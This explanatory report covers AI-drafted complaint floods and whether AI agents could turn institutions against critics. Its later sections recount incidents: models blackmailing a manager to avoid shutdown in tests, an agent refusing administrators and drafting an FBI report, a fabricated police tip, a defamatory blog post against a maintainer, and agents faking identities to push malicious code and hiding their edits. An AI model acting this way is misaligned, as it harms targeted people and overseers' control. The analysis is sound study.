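Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), citing a Guardian report, quotes the head of a body representing council lawyers as saying that a typical complaint to a local council used to run to about two pages and is now around ten times as long. Many of these complaints concern missed bin collections or planning decisions. iAfrica's *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations* reports that the head of the country's financial ombud told a radio station she knew of no case in which AI had improved a complainant's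 chances. Firms also send her office AI-written replies to complaints, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*.

These accounts come mostly from officials who want shorter letters or bigger budgets, and few are based on counts. But the accounts agree closely with one another. The officials also can't ignore what they receive. The UK's information regulator has told public authorities that a request for information drafted with AI still counts as a request.

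### Comments in other people's names

Public consultations give people who submit comments a reason to invent supporters. In June 2025, the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, and its board rejected the plan. Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) reports that agency staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about the message sent in their name.

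CiviClick's chief executive said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign and that the three people might have forgotten. The agency thought five replies were too few to draw a conclusion from. The consultant behind the campaign pointed out that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, so the board had other reasons to reject them.

Ten San Francisco Bay Area residents denied sending comments submitted in their names on clean-air rules. The comments came through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) called for a criminal investigation. New Mexico's environment department learned of about 42 possibly fraudulent comments among more than 17,500 on a data centre's air permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment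 portal following fraud reports* (2026). Nobody has shown that AI wrote the New Mexico comments, and some of the people named had met canvassers for the project. Using people's names without permission requires a list of names, and campaigners had such lists long before chatbots existed.

Other evidence suggests that junk comments do not yet swamp consultations. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments to US federal rules and finds that commenters usually address specific provisions and show specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted a commenter's wording in 11–26% of cases. But many of those comments were probably written before AI made drafting easy.

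These filings mostly concerned companies, public bodies and official decisions, but an older case involved critics. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (October 2024) described a small group of accounts, operating mainly in Vietnamese, that had used the company's models to draft complaints about posts by independent Vietnamese media. The complaints were short and generic, and were meant for Facebook and YouTube rather than a state institution. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not tell whether anyone had submitted the complaints. The posts it checked were still online.

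### When an office cannot read everything

Suppose a complaints office can review 500 complaints a year and receives 1,000, of which 200 are valid. If staff choose at random, they review about 100 valid ones. Then AI makes filing easier, and the office receives 3,000. The number of valid complaints rises to 250, because some people with a good case could not have written it up before. Staff can now review only one in six complaints, so they reach about 42 valid ones, fewer than half as many as before.

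Staff who notice this will stop choosing complaints at random and look for a quick sign that one is worth reading. Suppose they start with the polished ones, which give dates and cite a rule. Suppose also that 60% of valid complaints and 20% of the others were polished before AI, and that 90% of both are polished after it.

| How staff choose | Valid complaints reached out of 200, before AI | Valid complaints reached out of 250, after AI |
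|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 42 |
| Polished complaints first | 144 | 42 |

Staff could once use a filing's polish as a sign of its merit, because polish took effort and people with a real case were more willing to make that effort. Once generative AI lets anyone produce a polished filing with little effort, polish no longer helps staff identify the real cases.

They then need another shortcut for sorting complaints, and each one favours certain complainants. Putting the most serious allegations first rewards people who exaggerate. Trusting familiar senders favours law firms and large organisations over a retired nurse. Preferring complaints that are quick to check favours anyone with a ready-made file on a named person, such as the quarry company's file on Lind's late accounts.

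Even if staff choose complaints at random, the company can raise its chance of being picked by sending more of them. If it sends ten differently worded complaints about Lind under different names, there is about an 84% chance that staff will pick at least one, compared with 17% for a single complaint.

Simple counts are as easy to exploit without AI as with it. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone commenting on a US federal rule could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and Regulations.gov added that number to its public total. In their test, one total went from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal as a measure of public interest, when the true number was about 164,000. In September 2026, the government removed the question that asked commenters how many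 people they represented.

### Cheaper replies and cheaper sorting

AI can help targets too. In the version of the quarry case where Lind has told the truth, she backs down because her defence would cost €100,000 and she values her freedom to speak at €40,000. She would stand firm if AI cut the cost of that defence below €37,500. A reduction that large would be hard to achieve, because a chatbot can draft her motions and search her emails but can't testify for her or represent her at trial. The company can also use the money it saves through AI to send her more demands. If it sends twice as many and each reply takes her lawyer half as long, she saves nothing.

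Institutions could gain more. Software can group ten versions of the same accusation, pull the central claim out of 200 pages and compare it with the office's records. In Lind's case, that comparison would find the extension the charity regulator had given her for her late accounts. Some British councils already use AI to summarise documents, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. But a summary can leave out the one fact that matters, and institutions have reason to adopt AI more slowly than the people writing to them. Under current guidance, for instance, US federal judges may not use AI to draft their opinions.

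The balance between people who send bad complaints and the offices that handle them depends first on whether a bad complaint costs more to send than to reject. If sending costs €1 and rejecting costs €50, someone can use up €50,000 of an office's time for €1,000. If software cuts the cost of rejection to 50 cents, the same 1,000 complaints use up only €500.

Institutions can also make filing more expensive. The Financial Ombudsman Service now charges professional representatives, such as claims companies, £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. It received 47,300 complaints in the last quarter of 2025, down from 68,400 a year earlier, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). The service says that representatives now send better evidence. The fee probably explains only part of the fall. Complaints about commission on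 car loans, which regulators had put on hold, dropped by about 14,000, or two-thirds of the total decline, according to The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after 'extraordinary demand'*. Consumers who complain for themselves still pay nothing, so the fee doesn't shut out the people who benefit most from easier drafting.

Identity checks can also take little work. New Mexico now emails commenters so they can confirm or deny that they wrote the comment. This exposes a forgery that uses the victim's real email address, but not one that uses a new address set up in her name.

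The most important question for a target is whether the institution rejects a bad complaint before she has to respond. US federal judges can dismiss a hopeless lawsuit at that stage if the filer received a fee waiver, but they generally don't screen a lawsuit from a company that pays the $405 filing fee.

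## Whether an AI system could turn institutions against chosen people

People have used chatbots to write lawsuits and complaints, but a person still decided whom to accuse. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or an online account, with little step-by-step direction from anyone. If a critic stood in the way of its task, it might in principle make the accusation itself. The argument that this could work has three premises and a conclusion:

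1. Private actors without state power have got courts, police and regulators to punish their critics, or at least to put them through a costly process.
2. All they needed was an accusation, money, persistence and people to act for them.
3. An AI agent could supply these things or obtain them from others.
4. An AI agent could therefore get institutions to punish people too.

The cases of Wirecard, Thammakaset and the Guardian's Office are enough to establish the opening claim. The list of what private actors need is less certain because it differs from case to case. Tyler Barriss needed only a phone and a false story to send police to Andrew Finch's door. Thammakaset needed a legal right to complain and years of lawyers' work. Canary Mission's profiles led to arrests only because officials already wanted names.

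The conclusion is also limited to what an AI agent could do. It doesn't establish that one is likely to do this or would have any reason to. But a reason is not hard to imagine. Suppose the quarry company gives an agent access to its email and tells it to get the pit extension approved. The agent finds Anna Lind's objections on the village website, sees in a public register that her charity filed its accounts late, and reports her to the charity regulator. Nobody at the company picked Lind or knew about the report. The only motive anyone could find would be the lawful instruction to get a permit.

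### Why a government is a poorer comparison

An AI agent has no authority over officials, so like Wirecard's lawyers, it would have to persuade or mislead people who are free to ignore it. That makes Wirecard a closer precedent than a government that jails its critics, because a government commands its police. An officer who refuses an order can lose her job, and a minister whose first attempt fails can give another order or change the law.

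The history of private accusers is therefore more useful for working out where such an attempt would fail, because private accusers, unlike repressive states, cannot give officials orders. A prosecutor may decline the case, a judge may dismiss it, or a clerk may look up the extension that the regulator gave Lind.

The difference shrinks when officials already want to act against a certain kind of person. It would disappear if a government let an AI system decide whom to investigate. The system would then hold state power, and government repression would be the right comparison.

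### Bribery and blackmail

Someone without state power can also bribe or blackmail an official, but the official then knows she is doing wrong and can report the person who approached her. An accuser can use officials who believe they are acting properly. BaFin's staff, for example, thought they were protecting the market when they filed a complaint against two journalists. Filing a complaint is also legal, and agencies encourage it, so an AI agent's first step would look routine.

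There is more laboratory evidence that AI models attempt blackmail than that they falsely accuse critics. The Decoder's *Blackmail becomes go-to strategy for AI models facing shutdown* describes an Anthropic study of 16 models acting as email agents in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In a text-only version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time.

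Those rates apply to a scenario in which the researchers put a damaging secret and a reason to use it in the same inbox. An agent at the quarry company would rarely find anything comparable about a planning official. Training has also changed the results. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model, got a perfect score on Anthropic's test for this kind of behaviour.

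Blackmail is probably the better precedent for an AI agent that pressures one person directly, and accusation for one that needs an institution to do the harm. The two can overlap, since an agent might threaten to report Lind unless she deleted her post.

### What each channel asks of an accuser

Whether an AI agent could supply what a private accuser supplies depends on the channel. The table is again based on the usual rules in Europe and North America.

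| | Lawsuit | Criminal complaint | Regulatory complaint | Emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal standing** | An agent has none, so a person or company with a claim has to sue | Usually none needed to report; a private prosecution needs a person or company | Usually none needed | None needed |
| **Identity** | The court expects a named claimant | Police usually ask for a name, but some forms make it optional | Often optional | The operator may see a number and location |
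| **Money** | A court fee, and usually a lawyer's fee | None to report | Usually none | None |
| **Physical presence** | Somebody has to testify if the case goes far enough | Investigators will probably want to interview the complainant | Seldom needed | Not needed |
| **Who would answer for a false accusation** | The named claimant, and sometimes the lawyer | Anyone who knowingly caused the report; possibly nobody | The same, if the agency can trace it | The same, if police can trace the call |
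| **Could an agent do it alone?** | No | It could report, but would struggle to support the report | Yes, as far as the first review | Yes |

An AI agent could most easily use the channels where institutions know least about the sender. A single unsigned complaint may achieve little. The US Federal Trade Commission doesn't respond to each complaint, but it uses them to decide where to investigate, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. A large number of complaints could in principle affect that decision, and generative AI has made them easy to write.

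The agent would need a human partner to bring a lawsuit. Peter Thiel found one, but he had $10 million and lawyers who knew who he was. An agent can spend only money that somebody has made available to it. Each person it recruited might also ask who was paying, and a lawyer would normally have to know who the client was.

### A lawsuit in an agent's name

One AI agent seemed to go further than this in early 2026, when it reportedly sued a person in Orange County, North Carolina, for $100 over unpaid work and bad treatment on a joint project. *Một AI khởi kiện con người ra tòa*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, says a human filed the claim as the agent's "next friend", a role meant for people who can't act for themselves in court, such as children. The agent came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. US law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, so they cannot own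 property, sign contracts or sue.

The idea of an AI agent suing a human may well have come from a human. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) notes that the betting site Polymarket had opened a market on when this would first happen. According to Yellow, the odds rose from 19% to 45% within a day, and traders pointed out that a filing could settle the bet whatever its merit. Anyone who had bet on a lawsuit could therefore profit by filing one.

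Outsiders also could not tell which Moltbook users were agents. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher at the security company Wiz had found login details that would let a technically skilled person pose as any agent on the site. The case is better evidence that a person can hide behind an AI agent than that an agent can use a person to go to court.

### Reports to the authorities

Claudius is an AI agent that Anthropic and the safety firm Andon Labs developed to run vending machines in Anthropic's offices. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes a simulation run before its deployment. After ten days without a sale, Claudius closed the business, but a $2 fee was still coming out of its account. It drafted an urgent email to the FBI reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the administrators told it to continue its mission,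 it refused, saying the matter was now one for law enforcement. The email to the FBI was never sent.

In a 2025 test, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional drug company, where it found evidence of manipulated trial data. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, the model notified two federal agencies and a newsroom and attached documentation, although its instructions were vague. Its accusation was correct within the fiction, whereas Claudius had mistaken a routine charge for a crime. Models have therefore turned to the authorities without being told to, both when they were right and when they were badly wrong.

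On 18 July 2026 an AI agent sent a false report to a police force. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The page had not described a suspect. Anthropic's instructions barred logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

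The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company's records suggest that the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis could change that view. This is plausible because the tip named nobody and served no purpose in the task. But the police still received a fabricated eyewitness account. If investigators had believed it, they could have spent time looking for a nonexistent person or, worse, questioned someone who seemed to fit.

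Haiku 4.5 is also the model with the perfect score on the blackmail test. That test is designed to detect deliberate harm in a staged conflict, whereas the tip came from a routine exercise with no conflict. The same disclosure covered other government websites. The US State Department said an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026).

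### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In two other cases, agents targeted particular people without involving a state institution. One target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to the code, and he rejected it. The agent then looked into his past contributions and published a blog post about him. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the post accused Shambaugh of acting out of ego and fear of competition to "protect his little fiefdom". The agent later published an apology but kept offering code to other projects.

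People disagreed about how much of this the agent had done by itself. Shambaugh described the attack as autonomous in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, thought an agent running on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, might well behave like this unprompted, but that an operator could also very easily tell it to.

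The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. He called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, and he apologised to Shambaugh. He has an obvious reason to deny writing it, and nobody seems to have confirmed his account.

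Even if the operator is telling the truth, he made the agent hard to supervise by switching between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh points out in a post about this, copied on the Longterm Wiki, that the operator did not explain why he left the agent running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh worries that an employer's AI system might one day find the post and mark him as prejudiced. Even if the agent filed no complaint, officials could also come across such a post, as US immigration analysts did with Canary Mission's profiles.

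### The AISI incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found more elaborate pressure on a person in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, directed at real people and organisations.

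Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

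The conditions were unusual: some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope, and nobody had told it to avoid manipulating people. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the phrase "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the incident more seriously because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers.

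Mitchell's explanation fits the attempted attack better than it fits the invented supporters. In some runs, agents went beyond the exercise even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly. The count of 10 runs probably overstates how many agents found such methods independently, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents used.

This case offers some support for the claim that an agent could do what private accusers do. The agent chose a person because he controlled something it needed, persisted when challenged and created false witnesses to vouch for its trustworthiness. But it was trying to get his approval, not to have him punished, and it failed.

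None of these agents got a court, police force or regulator to punish anyone. As of 4 December 2026, there seems to be no public report of an AI agent doing so on its own initiative. The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring, because the Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had written the tip until Anthropic told them, and an agency that acted on a more convincing tip might never find out. But AI companies have been searching their records and publishing embarrassing incidents, and none of those incidents seems to be of this kind.

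### Should AI agents report wrongdoing?

A ban on AI agents contacting the authorities would prevent true tips as well as false ones. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that agents should sometimes break confidentiality to expose their makers. Machines handle far more information than people can monitor. For example, studies have found websites collecting data from visitors who had refused consent. Software could notice this, warn the company and, if nothing changed, inform an auditor and eventually a regulator.

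Slavkovik and colleagues do not want machines sending emails to whichever authority they choose. Under their proposal, a disclosure counts as protected whistleblowing only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It breaks a duty of secrecy, concerns the agent's maker and goes through an authorised reporting channel.
- The agent had privileged access to the information.
- It alleges wrongdoing that is more than trivial.
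- The allegation is coherent, and no reliable evidence contradicts it.
- The agent reports internally first, unless the matter is urgent enough to go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator.

An investigator then examines the claim, and the agent's identity stays sealed. Claudius's email would have failed the test because a $2 fee was not urgent enough to justify bypassing the company. The condition about evidence is weaker than it looks, since a false but coherent claim could meet it and the investigator would have to catch it later. For example, nothing on the Philadelphia page contradicted the claim that someone had been seen near the street.

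An AI system could also report its own users, which raises a different problem. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that detects a teenager's marijuana smoke. They favour very strong privacy in the home, and their proposal does not cover such reports, which they treat as exceptions to confidentiality. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* predicts that governments will not let developers decide whether AI systems report users. Once police know that a system can inform on its users, they will probably insist that it does.

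AI agents that rarely make mistakes could still send the authorities mostly false reports. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* that if agents performed a million tasks a day, a mistake in one task out of 10,000 would happen about 100 times a day. Suppose each mistake is a false report to the authorities, one task in 100,000 reveals a serious crime, and the agents report every such crime. The authorities would then receive 10 true reports and about 100 false ones a day, so only about 9% would be right. For half to be right, the error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000.

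People could also exploit a machine's duty to report. If Lind's charity used an agent to keep its accounts, someone could send it forged invoices and wait for it to report her. The regulator would then receive an accusation from an apparently neutral source inside the charity. Slavkovik and colleagues list such manipulation among the abuses a reporting system would have to prevent.

### What an agent lacks, and what it leaves behind

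A person who makes a false accusation risks money, a job and sometimes prison, but an AI agent has no assets or liberty to lose. It can also keep filing complaints long after a person would tire of the dispute, and may do so without any ill will towards the target.

In other ways an agent is in a worse position than a human accuser. It depends on a person or company for accounts and computing power, and that provider can shut it down. It also usually leaves detailed logs. The FBI found proof of Paulette Cooper's innocence by luck, but an investigator looking into an agent's accusation might find every draft and search recorded in order.

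Logs help only if somebody reads them in time. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of an alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started three days earlier. Anthropic took more than two months to find the Philadelphia tip. Shutting down an agent also doesn't withdraw what it has already sent, so if the charity regulator had opened a file on Lind, an official would still have to close it.

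### Who would answer for the accusation

Criminal law may have no one to punish when an AI agent commits the act. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* explains that most crimes require a guilty state of mind, which prosecutors may then struggle to find in anyone. In Pennsylvania it is a crime for "a person" to give police information about an offence when he knows he has none, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the fake tip, is not a person, and nothing published suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

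Civil liability could fill part of the gap. Lior fears that victims may have nobody to hold legally responsible, because neither the company nor anyone else clearly controlled the agent. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the people who create agents and give them tasks have to take responsibility for what the agents do.

A lawsuit in California may test part of this question. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. It wants a court to bar OpenAI from letting its technology enter other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A ruling against OpenAI would show that a company can be liable for intrusions by its agents, but false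 accusations raise different legal questions.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government has required AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. Notification would have helped Lind if the regulator had already begun questioning her, because the regulator would have learned that no human had made the complaint.

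### Punishing the accuser or checking the accusation

The existing safeguards against false accusers vary in how much they depend on having someone to punish.

| Safeguard | What makes it work | If an AI agent made the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Costs orders and fee shifting | A claimant with money to lose | They reach only the person or company that sued |
| Prosecution for a false report, or a suit for malicious prosecution | An identifiable accuser with a guilty state of mind | They may reach nobody |
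| Professional discipline | A lawyer who should have refused | It works only if the agent needs a lawyer |
| Filing fees and security for costs | Payment in advance | They work if somebody has to pay |
| Early dismissal and preliminary hearings | A judge who examines the claim | They work as before |
| Independent evidence before an agency acts | An official who checks the facts | It works as before, if staff can keep up |
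| A cautious police response | Officers who look before they use force | It works as before |

Punishment could become useful again if the law held whoever runs the agent liable. If a false accuser faced a €20,000 penalty and the authorities traced one in ten, the expected penalty would be €2,000. If the company running an agent were liable for the agent's false reports, and logs let investigators trace eight in ten, the expected penalty would be €16,000. That would give the company a good reason to watch the agent, though it would not deter the agent itself. It would have much less effect on an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's, whom investigators would first have to find.

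Checking an accusation protects the target even when nobody can trace who made it. If the regulator looks up Lind's extension, she is safe whether the report came from a rival, a company director or an unsupervised AI agent. Philadelphia's police say a person reviews every tip before they investigate and detectives look for corroboration, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект подаде фалшив сигнал за убийство* (2026). The false murder tip went to spam and never reached that review, and officials have not explained why.
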